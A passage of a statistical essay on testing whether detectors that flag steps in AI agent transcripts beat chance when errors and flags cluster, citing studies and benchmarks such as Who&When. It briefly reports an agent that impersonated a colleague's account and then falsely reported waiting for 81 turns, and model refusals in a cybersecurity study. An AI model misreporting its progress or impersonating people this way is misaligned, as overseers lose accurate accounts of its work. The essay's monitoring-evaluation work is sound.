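Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether earlier errors cause later ones. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. A turn counted as correct if the model had added the right amount to its previous total, so one mistake did not automatically make the next answer wrong. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters,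 which were almost perfect at that turn when the history contained no errors.

Sinha and colleagues changed the earlier errors and then observed the later ones, so their result is direct evidence that later errors depend on earlier ones. But Qwen3 models that reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 after a history full of errors as after a clean one. Many current agents also reason before they act, so the effect may be weaker in their transcripts.

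A mistake earlier in a transcript can affect a model's later work even when the model recognises the mistake. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), models tried to solve an arithmetic puzzle after seeing a wrong draft solution. Even when GPT-OSS-20B had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, it did much worse than it did without a draft, although Nemotron models partly recovered.

Models also tend to repeat the particular mistakes they have seen. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered hard multiple-choice questions after conversations that contained wrong answers, and more than 75% of their wrong choices matched one of those answers. With three wrong options per question, a wrong choice made at random would match a single earlier mistake a third of the time.

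Agents also repeat actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner through a company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. This one mistake produces 81 consecutive events if human readers label every such report, but only one if they label the whole wait as a single episode. How people label a transcript therefore partly determines how much its events depend on one another.

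The software that runs the agent can also affect how much its errors cluster. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, stopped any run in which the agent made the same tool call with the same arguments three times within six steps. This rule cuts off the longest bursts, so the same agent's errors could be more clustered under software without it.

Events can cluster without one causing another, because different phases of a task have different event rates. For example, an agent can't fail a test before it has written any code. Even if events are independent within each phase, over the whole run they will cluster in the phases where they are common.

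Similarly, separate runs of the same task can be related because they share its pitfalls. Khanal and colleagues quote a result from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks and had a 25% chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, that chance would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. Evidently, some tasks were consistently easier than others.

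Runs of different tasks can depend on one another if they share a service. Wang and colleagues found that a content filter at the model provider had crashed 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs in Who&When, a collection of failed runs by groups of agents. An evaluator who treated those crashes as independent failures would count one cause 26 times.

### Why flags come in runs

No published study seems to have measured how strongly a transcript detector's flags depend on one another, but there is good reason to expect some dependence. Suppose a language model judges each step from that step and the nine before it. One suspicious message then appears in ten successive inputs and may trigger ten successive flags. If the detector's input also includes its own earlier verdicts, it may repeat them, as the models in the running-total experiment repeated their errors. In the extreme case, a detector counts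 every step after its first flag as flagged.

If the events come in bursts, an accurate detector's flags must cluster too. To find out how much clustering the detector itself adds, an evaluator can run it on transcripts that don't contain the behaviour and check whether its false alarms cluster. Judging each step in a separate call, without overlapping context, would remove one source of dependence but not all of them, because a model that misclassifies one kind of message will probably misclassify the next message of that kind.

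### Comparing errors with an independent process

The most direct comparison for agents comes from Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*. At each step of a run, they inferred the task state implied by the agent's behaviour, such as which orders it treated as cancelled, and compared this with the true state. They called a series of consecutive steps with a large mismatch an avalanche.

For the retail tasks in τ-bench, Song and Cai compared the avalanches with a random process that had the same average error rate but independent steps. The random process produced less clustering and fewer large bursts than the real data. They got a better fit from a two-state Markov model, in which the chance of an error depends on whether the previous step had one. They report the direction of these differences but not their size. In a puzzle task, they measured how strongly errors persisted using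 an exponent that would be about 0 for independent errors and 2 for a random walk. The exponent was between 1.38 and 1.52.

Song and Cai measured dependence between errors, but some of it comes from how they define an error. If an agent wrongly believes an order was cancelled, the mismatch counts as an error until something corrects it, even if the agent makes no further mistakes. Detections of individual bad actions would therefore cluster less than the errors Song and Cai measured.

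They also found that errors did not persist in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where agents left incorrect states with probability 0.97 and correct ones with probability 0.82. But Sinha and colleagues report that earlier errors led to later ones in ALFWorld too. Both results can be true, since an agent may recover quickly from each error and still be more likely to make another.

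Khanal and colleagues inferred dependence from success rates instead of measuring it step by step. They ran ten models on 396 tasks of different lengths, in 23,392 runs. If each step fails independently with the same probability, the success rate should fall geometrically with length. For one model, Qwen3 30B, it fell faster. Its success rate of 75.8% on short tasks implied about 33% on tasks four times as long, but the actual rate was 22.2%. Khanal and colleagues attribute such gaps to positive correlation between errors, because an agent that goes wrong tends to stay wrong.

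That inference is doubtful, because positive correlation alone would make success decline more slowly. If two steps each have a 10% chance of error, both go right 81% of the time when the errors are independent, and 90% of the time when they always occur together. Correlated errors are concentrated in fewer runs, so more runs have none. A faster decline suggests that the error rate rises during a run, or that the longer tasks are harder.

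### Dependence between tasks in one conversation

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, looked for dependence between whole tasks. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 a series of benchmark questions in one continuous conversation for reasoning and another for coding. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to the sequence of right and wrong answers. In such a model, the conversation is always in one of several unobserved states, each with its own success rate, and the current state affects which one comes next. With only one state, the answers are independent.

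The model was fitted to the first 70% of each conversation and tested on the rest. One state predicted best in two of the four conversations, Claude's coding and GPT-5.2's reasoning. In the other two, extra states raised the log of the predicted probability by 0.2 to 0.3. This made the actual outcomes only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as probable under the model, which is very weak evidence of dependence.

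Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that ignoring dependence may make reliability estimates overconfident, noting that the hidden Markov model gave a much wider range of plausible success rates for Claude's reasoning than a model that assumed independent answers. But most of the extra width seems to come from the hidden Markov model's flexibility. Its range was about as wide after they shuffled the answers into random order (0.228, compared with 0.218 before), which should have destroyed any dependence. When they simulated independent answers, its range was still more than five times as wide as the other model's.

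The study measured dependence in real conversations and also simulated it. In the simulation with strong dependence, the hidden Markov model predicted clearly better than the independent one, so the method can detect dependence if it is strong enough. The weak result on real data is probably weak evidence about agents, because consecutive benchmark questions are much less related than consecutive steps of a task.

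### Following an error through a run

In their November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs in full and record where the error that led to each failure began, how it spread and whether anything corrected it. The error typically began 18% of the way through the run. In 74 runs, the agents kept and reused the wrong information.

Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the wrong information. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent fell into the same loop in a different form. In a transcript like this, one cause may produce several bursts of errors separated by stretches of apparently normal work.

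Wang and colleagues traced dependence case by case but did not calculate how strong it was or compare the runs with an independent process. They included only failed runs, which exaggerates how long errors last because it leaves out runs in which an agent caught its mistake and succeeded. No human checked how reliable the language model's annotations were, although in 59% of the 88 runs with human labels, the model placed the start of the error within one step of the step people had blamed.

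Of the 95 errors in the study, 58 began while agents were planning or carrying out actions, and only one began while they were handing over the result. These are counts, not rates, so the difference between phases may arise because agents spend more steps planning and acting.

### The case for independence

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues consider independence a reasonable assumption when each task runs in a fresh session, because nothing carries over from one task to the next. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, says the assumption requires the tester to draw tasks independently from the same population, keep the system's configuration fixed and reset the system between tasks. Even then, Zhao warns, separate requests may share users, retrieved documents or cached data.

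Some engineers build systems that assume separate calls to a model are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Lyzr, describes a system that gives each small task to several models and uses the majority answer. If each model is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, at least three out of five will be wrong only 0.12% of the time.

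Patel and colleagues measured the correlation between errors. It was 0.42 between calls to the same model, 0.18 when they raised the model's sampling temperature to vary its output, and 0.08 between different families of models. They regard 0.08 as tolerable, but at that correlation their formula for correlated errors gives an upper limit of about 0.5%, more than four times the figure for independent errors. Separate calls can still misunderstand a hard question in the same way, even though they share no history.

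These arguments support treating separate runs as roughly independent once the analyst has allowed for differences between tasks. They don't apply to steps within a single transcript, which always share a history. For step marking, it seems sensible to assume that events depend on one another unless the transcripts being tested suggest otherwise.

### Checking a set of transcripts

An evaluator can use three simple statistics to look for clustering in the labelled events and in the flags. All three require the steps in their original order and a record of where each run began and ended.

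The variance-to-mean ratio measures how unevenly the events are spread. The analyst cuts the transcript into blocks of equal length, counts the events in each and divides the variance of the counts by their mean. For a Poisson process the ratio is about 1. In the earlier example, a burst of ten events occurs at steps 101 to 110 of a 200-step transcript. If the transcript is cut into ten blocks of 20 steps, one block contains all ten events, so the mean is 1, the variance is 10 and the ratio is 10. Random placement would produce a ratio above about 1.9 one time in 20.

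The result depends on block length. With one-step blocks, every count is 0 or 1, and the ratio is about 0.95 however the events are arranged. Very long blocks leave too few counts to compare. It is worth trying several lengths and reporting the result for each.

Clustering can also be detected from the gaps between events, without dividing the transcript into blocks. If events occur independently at one step in 20, about 5% of gaps will be a single step and about 36% will be longer than 20 steps. Clustered events have more very short and very long gaps. In the example, all nine gaps are one step long. Standard tests compare the gaps with an exponential distribution, which is continuous, but gaps in a transcript are whole numbers of steps. It is therefore safer to compare them with the gaps in simulated transcripts that have the same number of randomly placed events.

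Autocorrelation shows how far the dependence extends. The analyst writes a 1 for each step with an event and a 0 for every other step, then correlates the series with a copy of itself shifted by *k* steps. For independent events, the correlation is close to zero at every shift. In the example, it is 0.89 at a shift of one step and about −0.06 at a shift of ten. An analyst who makes surrogates by shuffling blocks of steps would want blocks much longer than ten steps here.

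None of these statistics shows why the events cluster, but comparing several runs of the same task may help. If the bursts always come at the same stage, a change of phase is the more likely explanation. If they come at different points, one event may be setting off the next.

### Busy transcripts and quiet ones

Pooling transcripts can make events look clustered when they are not. Suppose there are 20 transcripts of 200 steps each. Ten come from easy tasks and have two errors each, and ten come from hard tasks and have 18 each. Within every transcript, the errors fall at random.

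If the evaluator pools all 200 blocks of 20 steps, the variance-to-mean ratio is about 1.5, while random placement would rarely give more than 1.2. But the ratio within a typical transcript is close to 1. Pooling the gaps is misleading in the same way, because busy transcripts have many short gaps and quiet ones have long gaps.

To keep differences in event rate between transcripts from distorting the result, the evaluator can calculate each statistic within a transcript, using that transcript's own event rate, and then average across transcripts. Alternatively, the evaluator can repeatedly place each transcript's events at random within that transcript and recalculate the pooled ratio each time, to see what ratio the differences in rate would produce by themselves.

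Placing events at random within their own transcripts is a fair baseline if only the rates of events differ between transcripts, but not if events cluster within a transcript. The refusals in UK AISI's cybersecurity study probably involved both differing rates and clustering, since one model refused almost throughout some of its transcripts but not the others.

### When a test finds no clustering

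A transcript may pass all these checks because its events are independent, or because it has too few events for the checks to detect dependence. Seismologists faced this problem after a series of very large earthquakes between 2004 and 2011. Several researchers tested whether such earthquakes cluster worldwide and found the record consistent with a Poisson process.

In *Power of earthquake cluster detection tests*, Dimer de Oliveira (2018) asked how often tests for earthquake clustering detect it when it exists. He simulated 10,000 records, each 110 years long, from a process designed to produce clusters. Active periods of 15 years began at random about three times a century, and during them earthquakes occurred at a rate of four per decade. The records averaged about 13 earthquakes each.

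A test of the gaps between earthquakes rejected the Poisson model at the 0.05 level in only about 40% of the records, and a test of the number of earthquakes per period rejected it in about 20%. The best test used the time taken by several successive earthquakes and rejected the model in 70% to 80% of cases. However, Dimer de Oliveira assumed a long-term rate for this test instead of estimating the rate from each record. An evaluator with one transcript would not know the long-term rate of the events in it.

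These percentages apply to one artificial process, and tighter bursts would be easier to detect. Any of the tests would detect clustering if an agent made ten errors in ten successive steps. But they could easily miss loose clustering in a transcript with 13 events, so a p-value of 0.3 from a gap test is not a good reason to adopt a random-placement null.

Testing more transcripts makes clustering easier to detect, even if each has few events. Suppose an evaluator applies a gap test with 40% power to 20 independent transcripts, all clustered to the same degree. At the 0.05 level, the test should reject independence in about eight of them. If the events were independent, it would do so in only one on average, and in four or more less than 2% of the time. If the test rejects independence in only one or two transcripts, the evaluator can rule out clustering of that strength with some confidence,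 but not weaker clustering.

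## How much dependence distorts the test

Clustering does not always invalidate a random-placement null. If a flag counts only when it falls on the exact step of an event, clustering distorts the test only slightly unless both the events and the flags cluster. A tolerance window makes the test more sensitive to clustering, and pooling many transcripts can make a test that was too lenient too strict.

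### The variance of an overlap

Exact matching in a long transcript is the easiest case to work out. Let *E*ₜ be 1 if step *t* is an event and 0 otherwise, and let *F*ₜ be 1 if the detector flags step *t* and 0 otherwise. The hit count is the sum of *E*ₜ*F*ₜ over all *n* steps. If events make up a share *a* of the steps and flags a share *b*, a useless detector gets *nab* hits on average, and the excess over that average is

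hits − *nab* = Σ (*E*ₜ − *a*)(*F*ₜ − *b*).

Suppose that the two series are independent of each other and that each behaves in the same way from start to finish. The variance of the excess is then a sum over all pairs of steps, and each pair contributes the covariance of its events times the covariance of its flags. Pairing every step with itself gives *na*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*), which is the variance under independent placement. Two steps that are *k* apart add an amount proportional to *e*(*k*)*f*(*k*), where *e*(*k*) and *f*(*k*) are the autocorrelations of the events and the flags at a shift of *k* steps. There are almost *n* such pairs for each *k*, and each counts twice, so clustering multiplies the variance by about

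1 + 2[*e*(1)*f*(1) + *e*(2)*f*(2) + *e*(3)*f*(3) + …].

M. S. Bartlett published an early version of this result in 1935, for series in which each value depends directly only on the previous one. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) trace its later extensions in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*.

Since the formula multiplies the two autocorrelations, the factor is 1 if either series is uncorrelated. The table shows how a z-score of 2.5 (a hit count 2.5 standard deviations above average) changes, assuming the autocorrelations shrink by a constant ratio with each step. The last column shows how often a useless detector would pass a one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold if the analyst ignored the clustering.

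| Event autocorrelation | Flag autocorrelation | Variance factor | Corrected z-score | Useless detectors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 0.9ᵏ | 0.1ᵏ | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7% |
| 0.6ᵏ | 0.6ᵏ | 2.1 | 1.7 | 13% |
| 0.8ᵏ | 0.8ᵏ | 4.6 | 1.2 | 22% |

These amounts of clustering are not extreme. If events make up 5% of steps, an autocorrelation of 0.6ᵏ means that an event has a 62% chance of being followed by another, so the average run lasts 2.6 steps. With 0.8ᵏ, the average run lasts about five steps. A 200-step transcript with a variance factor of 4.6 carries about as much information as 44 independent steps. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) points out that as the autocorrelations of two series approach 1, the data become equivalent to a single observation.

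Afyouni and his co-authors compared activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of someone else's. The two recordings were unrelated, so about six regions should have come out significant by chance at the 0.05 threshold. The uncorrected test found 40, and a test corrected for autocorrelation found three. For one region with almost no autocorrelation, the correction barely changed the z-score, as the formula predicts.

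The same problem can reverse a published conclusion. Geneticists had reported that stretches of DNA whose copy number varies between people overlap genes less than randomly relocated stretches do. But the variable stretches tend to cluster. *Subsampling Methods for Genomic Inference* (Bickel, Boley and colleagues, 2010) allowed for this clustering and for differences between parts of the genome, and its results pointed to a different conclusion.

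The formula requires estimates of the autocorrelations, and those at long shifts are mostly noise. Afyouni and his co-authors discuss rules for ignoring them, such as dropping every shift longer than a fifth of the series, which would be 40 steps here. The estimated variance can even come out negative. In that case, *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* follows the usual advice and uses the value for uncorrelated series. This leaves the test uncorrected, so an evaluator with ten events should probably simulate the null baseline instead.

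### What a tolerance window adds

A tolerance window creates correlation between nearby steps even when the detector's flags are independent. With a tolerance of one step, each flag covers three steps in a row. If independent flags fall on 6% of steps, the autocorrelation of coverage is about 0.65 at a shift of one step and 0.31 at two.

The covered steps replace the flags in the formula. If the events are independent, the factor is still 1. If the events have an autocorrelation of 0.6ᵏ at lag k, the factor rises from 1 with exact matching to 2.0 with a tolerance of one step and 3.2 with a tolerance of five. An evaluator who uses a tolerance window therefore can't assume the simple null is safe just because the flags are independent.

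A fixed window gives a better score than one that shrinks where events are crowded, but its p-value still depends on the null baseline. Event synchronization, a method from brain research, shrinks the window by limiting the tolerance to half the shortest neighbouring gap. Odenweller and Donner (2019), in *Disentangling synchrony from serial dependency in paired event time series*, found that this method has trouble detecting real links between clustered events. When events occur at successive steps, the tolerance is only half a step, so a flag one step away no longer counts. A fixed window of the kind that Donges and colleagues used for floods and epidemics was much less affected.

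### Counting the 200-step example again

In the 200-step example, the detector's five hits had a p-value of 0.015 if events and flags were scattered independently. Suppose instead that the ten events come in two runs of five, far apart, and the 12 flags in two runs of six. The analyst can see what a useless detector would score by joining the transcript's end to its start and placing each run of flags at random on the resulting loop.

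A run of six flags covers eight steps, because the tolerance adds one step at each end, so it covers any given event with probability 8/200, or 0.04. The probability that at least one of the two runs covers the event is 1 − 0.96², or 0.078, so the average number of hits is 0.78. Scattered flags would average 1.66, because their windows overlap less.

The analyst finds the chance of five or more hits by counting where the runs of flags can start. Each run has 200 possible starting positions, so two runs have 200 × 200 = 40,000 combinations.

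- A run of flags catches all five events in one run of events from four starting positions, or eight counting both runs of events. At least one of the two runs of flags does this in 40,000 − 192² = 3,136 combinations.
- A run of flags catches exactly one, two, three or four events in a given run of events from two starting positions each. If the two runs of flags partly cover different runs of events, they reach five or more hits between them in 80 combinations.
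- If they partly cover the same run of events from opposite ends, they catch all five in 40 combinations.

The total is 3,256 out of 40,000, or 0.081. The detector that passed with a p-value of 0.015 now fails at the 0.05 threshold. (Ruling out combinations in which the two runs of flags overlap changes the answer only to 0.082.)

It is useful to compare this with what happens if only one series comes in runs.

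| Events | Flags | Average hits | Chance of no hits | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Scattered | 1.66 | 16% | 0.015 |
| Two runs of five | Scattered | 1.66 | 42% | 0.077 |
| Scattered | Two runs of six | 0.78 | 44% | 0.0006 |
| Two runs of five | Two runs of six | 0.78 | 77% | 0.081 |

Runs of events distort the test most. One scattered flag that lands in the middle of a run catches three events, so two lucky flags can produce five hits. Runs of flags have the opposite effect when the events are scattered. The flags cover only 16 steps in total, and five of the ten events would have to fall there separately. In that case 0.015 is far too high, and a random-placement null would understate the evidence for the detector.

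Correcting the variance alone would not have helped in this example. When both series come in runs, the hit count has an average of 0.78 and a standard deviation of about 1.6, so five hits is 2.6 standard deviations above average. On a normal curve, that gives a p-value of about 0.005, which is even further from 0.081 than the original answer. A normal curve describes the hit count badly because the count is usually zero and occasionally jumps to five. The variance formula is meant for long records with many runs.

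### Terrorist attacks and hate speech

*Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?* (Scharwächter and Müller, 2020) compares 17 severe Islamist terrorist attacks in Western Europe and North America from 2015 to 2017 with the daily number of tweets containing each of three keywords. An attack counts as a hit if the number of tweets exceeds a threshold on the day of the attack or any of the next seven days. The attacks are sparse, but the days above the threshold cluster because each day's tweet count depends on the previous day's.

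The simple null treats successive days as independent. If 5% of days exceed the threshold, the probability that at least one of eight successive days exceeds it is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. But if the high days come in runs of eight, only about 9% of eight-day windows include a high day, so the simple null greatly overestimates the number of hits expected by chance.

Scharwächter and Müller corrected for the dependence between days by directly estimating the chance that a window contains a day above the threshold. They cut the series into eight-day blocks, took the highest value in each and fitted a standard extreme-value distribution to these maxima. The rest of the calculation is binomial as before, and the attacks still have to be far enough apart for their windows to be roughly independent.

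Both nulls were tested on three artificial series, one with independent values and two in which nearby values were related. For each series, the simulation generated 1,000 unrelated sets of 32 events and counted the hits. The simple null matched the simulated hit counts only for the series with independent values, while the corrected null matched them closely for all three.

Correcting for dependence can change the p-value a lot. Scharwächter and Müller give the example of #notinmyname, a hashtag that Muslims used to condemn the attacks. After four of the 17 attacks, its use exceeded its level on 95% of all days. If days above that level were independent, chance alone would produce 5.7 hits on average, and the p-value would be about 0.88. The corrected null gives 0.24. Neither p-value is significant, and the example is only illustrative because raw tweet counts drift over time.

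In the main analysis, which removed the drift and tested many thresholds together, attacks were followed by bursts of the anti-Muslim hashtag #stopislam (p = 0.03), but there was no significant link for the other two keywords. The test found the #stopislam link with tolerance windows of four to eight days, but not with windows of nine days or more.

In transcript evaluation, flags correspond to high-volume days and events correspond to attacks. If a detector flags in long runs but the events are rare and well separated, the evaluator mainly needs to correct the share of the transcript that the flags cover. The evaluator can count that share without using an extreme-value distribution.

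### When ignoring dependence makes a test too strict

A test can be too strict because runs of flags lower the average number of hits, or because regular spacing between flags narrows the spread of that number. Suppose a detector stays silent for ten steps after each flag to avoid repeat flags. Its flags then have a slightly negative autocorrelation over those ten steps. If it flags 6% of steps and the events have an autocorrelation of 0.6ᵏ, the variance factor for exact matching is about 0.8, and a useless detector would pass at the 0.05 threshold only about 3% of the time. The effect is small because flags are rare, so a silent period removes few of them. If events and flags are both regularly spaced at the same interval, however, the product of their autocorrelations is positive, and the test is too lenient.

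In *Serial Spike Time Correlations Affect Probability Distribution of Joint Spike Events*, Shahi, van Vreeswijk and Pipa (2016) found both kinds of error in simulated nerve cells. They generated pairs of unrelated cells and counted how often both fired within the same four milliseconds. When long gaps between firings tended to follow long gaps, and short gaps tended to follow short ones, a test that assumed a Poisson process found too many false links. When long and short gaps tended to alternate, the test could find too few.

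Shahi and colleagues also compared these cells with cells that had the same distribution of gaps in random order, and the spread of the coincidence counts still differed. Gap shuffling may therefore leave the test too lenient if a detector's bursts come close together.

### Pooling steps across transcripts

Most evaluators have many transcripts, and pooling all the steps as if each were a separate trial makes the margin of error too small. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, explains that this mistake is hard to notice because treating related observations as independent doesn't change the estimate itself.

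Survey statisticians measure the problem with the design effect, described in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models. If observations come in groups of average size *m*, and two observations from the same group have correlation ρ, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

1 + ρ(*m* − 1).

Suppose a detector catches half of the 200 events in a set of 20 transcripts with ten events each. If the events were independent, the 95% interval for recall would be about 43% to 57%. If catching one event has a correlation of 0.3 with catching another in the same transcript, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7. The 200 events then give only as much precision as about 54 independent ones, and the interval widens to 37% to 63%.

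Real corrections can be larger. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) studied how long lines of code survive before someone removes them. Its earlier analyses treated hundreds of thousands of lines as independent, although programmers often remove many at once. Allowing for correlation within each software project made the confidence intervals 2.4 to 19 times as wide, and only six of 15 effects remained significant.

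To test a detector against chance, the evaluator can score each transcript separately and combine the results. Donges and colleagues did this with countries, adding up the matches from each country and dividing by the total number of events. With transcripts, the evaluator adds up the hits and compares the total with totals from surrogates made separately for each transcript.

Adding more transcripts does not fix a bad null baseline. Suppose 20 transcripts resemble the 200-step example, with both events and flags in runs. A useless detector would catch 20 × 0.78, or about 16, events on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. The random-placement null predicts 33. A detector that catches 30 events is almost two standard deviations better than a useless one, but looks slightly worse than chance against that null. The null was too lenient with a single transcript, but eventually becomes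 too strict as transcripts are added. Its error in the average grows in proportion to the number of transcripts, while the spread grows only with the square root of that number.

If the events come in runs but the flags are scattered, the test uses the wrong spread, although its average is right. It then passes useless detectors too often, however many transcripts the evaluator adds. With 20 transcripts, a useless detector would pass at the 0.05 threshold about 12% of the time.

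### Resampling whole transcripts or tasks

An evaluator who wants a margin of error instead of a p-value can use a bootstrap that draws whole transcripts with replacement. This keeps all the steps of a transcript together and preserves any dependence between them. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used 1,000 such draws to evaluate methods of judging agents' steps. One language-model judge had an AUROC of 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.76. To compare several detectors, the evaluator should score all of them on the same draws, so that a draw with many difficult transcripts affects every detector. *trajectory-judge* (2026) does this with five automated judges.

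Resampling individual transcripts is not enough if several come from the same task. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) resamples tasks because repeated attempts at a task share a goal, tools and an environment. Ten attempts at each of five tasks give 50 transcripts but only five independent groups.

Tasks can also be related to one another. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) studies benchmarks for agents that operate apps. Tasks in one app share menus and ways of navigating, so an agent that struggles with one often struggles with others. The paper reports that intervals which ignore this can miss the true success rate more than half the time. Its alternative is a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples task templates within each app, then different versions of each template, then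 repeated runs. It doesn't resample the apps, because the benchmark's designers chose them deliberately. The interval therefore applies to those apps and provides little information about performance on new ones. An evaluator who wants to know whether a detector will work on new kinds of task should resample the kinds of task too.

The usual corrected standard errors need enough groups to be reliable, and *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50. With 11 to 20 groups, tests at the 0.05 threshold give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

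### A permutation test for grouped data

An evaluator can also permute whole groups. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, developed such a test for simulated market research, in which language models play shoppers. The researcher wants to know which of two messages works better, such as one about sneakers and one about boots. Each simulated shopper reads several phrasings of both messages and answers whether it would buy the product.

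Standard tests treat the shoppers as independent. But a particular phrasing tends to push all of them in the same direction, so 50 shoppers who read the same few phrasings provide much less information than 50 independent people. Helm and Priebe split phrasings of the sneaker message into two halves and compared them. Both halves carried the same message, so any difference was a false positive. With 50 shoppers, the sign test, which counts how many shoppers prefer each message, found a difference in 31% to 72% of trials at the 0.05 threshold for nine of the ten models. (The tenth always answered yes.) Adding shoppers raised the false-positive rate. For one model, it rose from 18% with ten shoppers to 54% with 50.

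The permutation test first averages the difference between the messages across all shoppers for each phrasing. It then randomly reverses the signs of these averages and recalculates the overall difference, many times. If the messages are equally good, each average is as likely to be positive as negative. Reversing a sign affects all shoppers' responses to that phrasing together. The false-positive rate was at most 8% for every model.

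The same method would work for comparing a detector with a simple rule. The evaluator calculates the difference in hits for each task, repeatedly flips the signs of these differences at random, and checks how often the total is at least as large as the real one. Five retries of one failed command would then affect only one task's difference. The test assumes that the detector and the rule would be interchangeable if they were equally good, so they should flag similar numbers of steps.

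As with circular shifts, having few groups limits how small the p-value can be. Five phrasings have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest exact two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. An exact test therefore needs at least six phrasings to find a difference significant at the 0.05 threshold. Helm and Priebe sampled combinations at random instead of listing them all, which may explain why their test sometimes found a difference with only five, so those results deserve some caution.

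They also compared ways to divide a fixed number of queries. With 50 shoppers and one of the larger models, the difference between sneakers and boots was detected in 49% of trials using five phrasings repeated 20 times each, and in every trial using 20 phrasings repeated five times each. An evaluator with a limited budget for human labels would probably do better to label a few runs of many tasks than many runs of a few tasks.

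## What a better-than-chance result shows about a detector

A better-than-chance result against a suitable null baseline can show that a detector's flags are related to the labels, but not that the labels are right or that the detector is good enough to use. In AI evaluation, some detectors have done no better than chance partly because of the labels, and others could have beaten chance despite serious faults.

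### Losing to a random guess

Some detectors appeared to do worse than guessing on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* The runs come from 127 systems in which several language-model agents take turns working on a task. An algorithm generated 126 of these systems, and their transcripts have five to ten steps. People designed the other system, Magentic-One, by hand, and its 58 transcripts have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest step where a correct action would have turned the failure into a success.

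Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model, mainly GPT-4o, to find the decisive step. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole transcript and picks a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In binary search, it picks which half of the transcript contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

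The table gives the percentage of decisive steps that each method found. In some tests, the model also received the correct answer to the agents' task.

| Method | Generated systems, with answer | Generated systems, no answer | Hand-crafted, with answer | Hand-crafted, no answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| Step by step | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 14.2 |
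| Binary search | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 13.6 |
| Random guess, as published | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 11.6 |
| Random guess, recalculated | 12.0 | 12.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.1 |

The best average was 14.2%, and the all-at-once method scored below the published random baseline. But Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they calculated that baseline. Naagarajan and Streif recalculated it as the average of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of steps in a transcript, and matched the published figure for the hand-crafted system but not for the generated ones. The published 19.1% for the generated systems seems impossible for a uniform guess, because their transcripts have five to ten steps, with a mean of 8.7, so the average of 1/*n* can't be higher than about 12.6%.

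With the recalculated baseline, the all-at-once method does about as well as chance on the generated systems, and the other two do better. On the hand-crafted system, the worst result was two correct answers out of 58, where random guessing would average 2.4, and the best was five, which random guessing would equal or beat about 9% of the time. Neither result is good evidence of a difference from chance. With 58 runs, a method needs six correct answers to pass at the 0.05 threshold, and a method twice as good as chance would get at least six only about a third of the time.

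Chance accuracy also depends heavily on transcript length. A random guess is right 20% of the time in a five-step transcript and 0.8% of the time in a 130-step one. Zhang and colleagues divided the hand-crafted system's transcripts into five groups by length, and every method's accuracy fell to nearly zero in the longest group, which had 93 to 130 steps. If the groups are about equal in size, the longest group has about 12 transcripts, and a detector ten times better than chance would find the right step in about one of them.

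They also accepted any answer within five steps of the label, which raised the scores on the hand-crafted system to between 34% and 43%. They gave no random baseline for this more lenient score. Judging by the transcripts' lengths, a random guess would fall within five steps of the label roughly a third of the time.

### Later results on the same runs

Later methods leave little doubt that language models can beat random guessing on Who&When. In *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a model proposes a decisive step, then checks in separate calls whether the step is a mistake, whether it is the first one that mattered and whether correcting it would have saved the run. The process repeats until the checks give high enough confidence scores or it reaches a set number of rounds.

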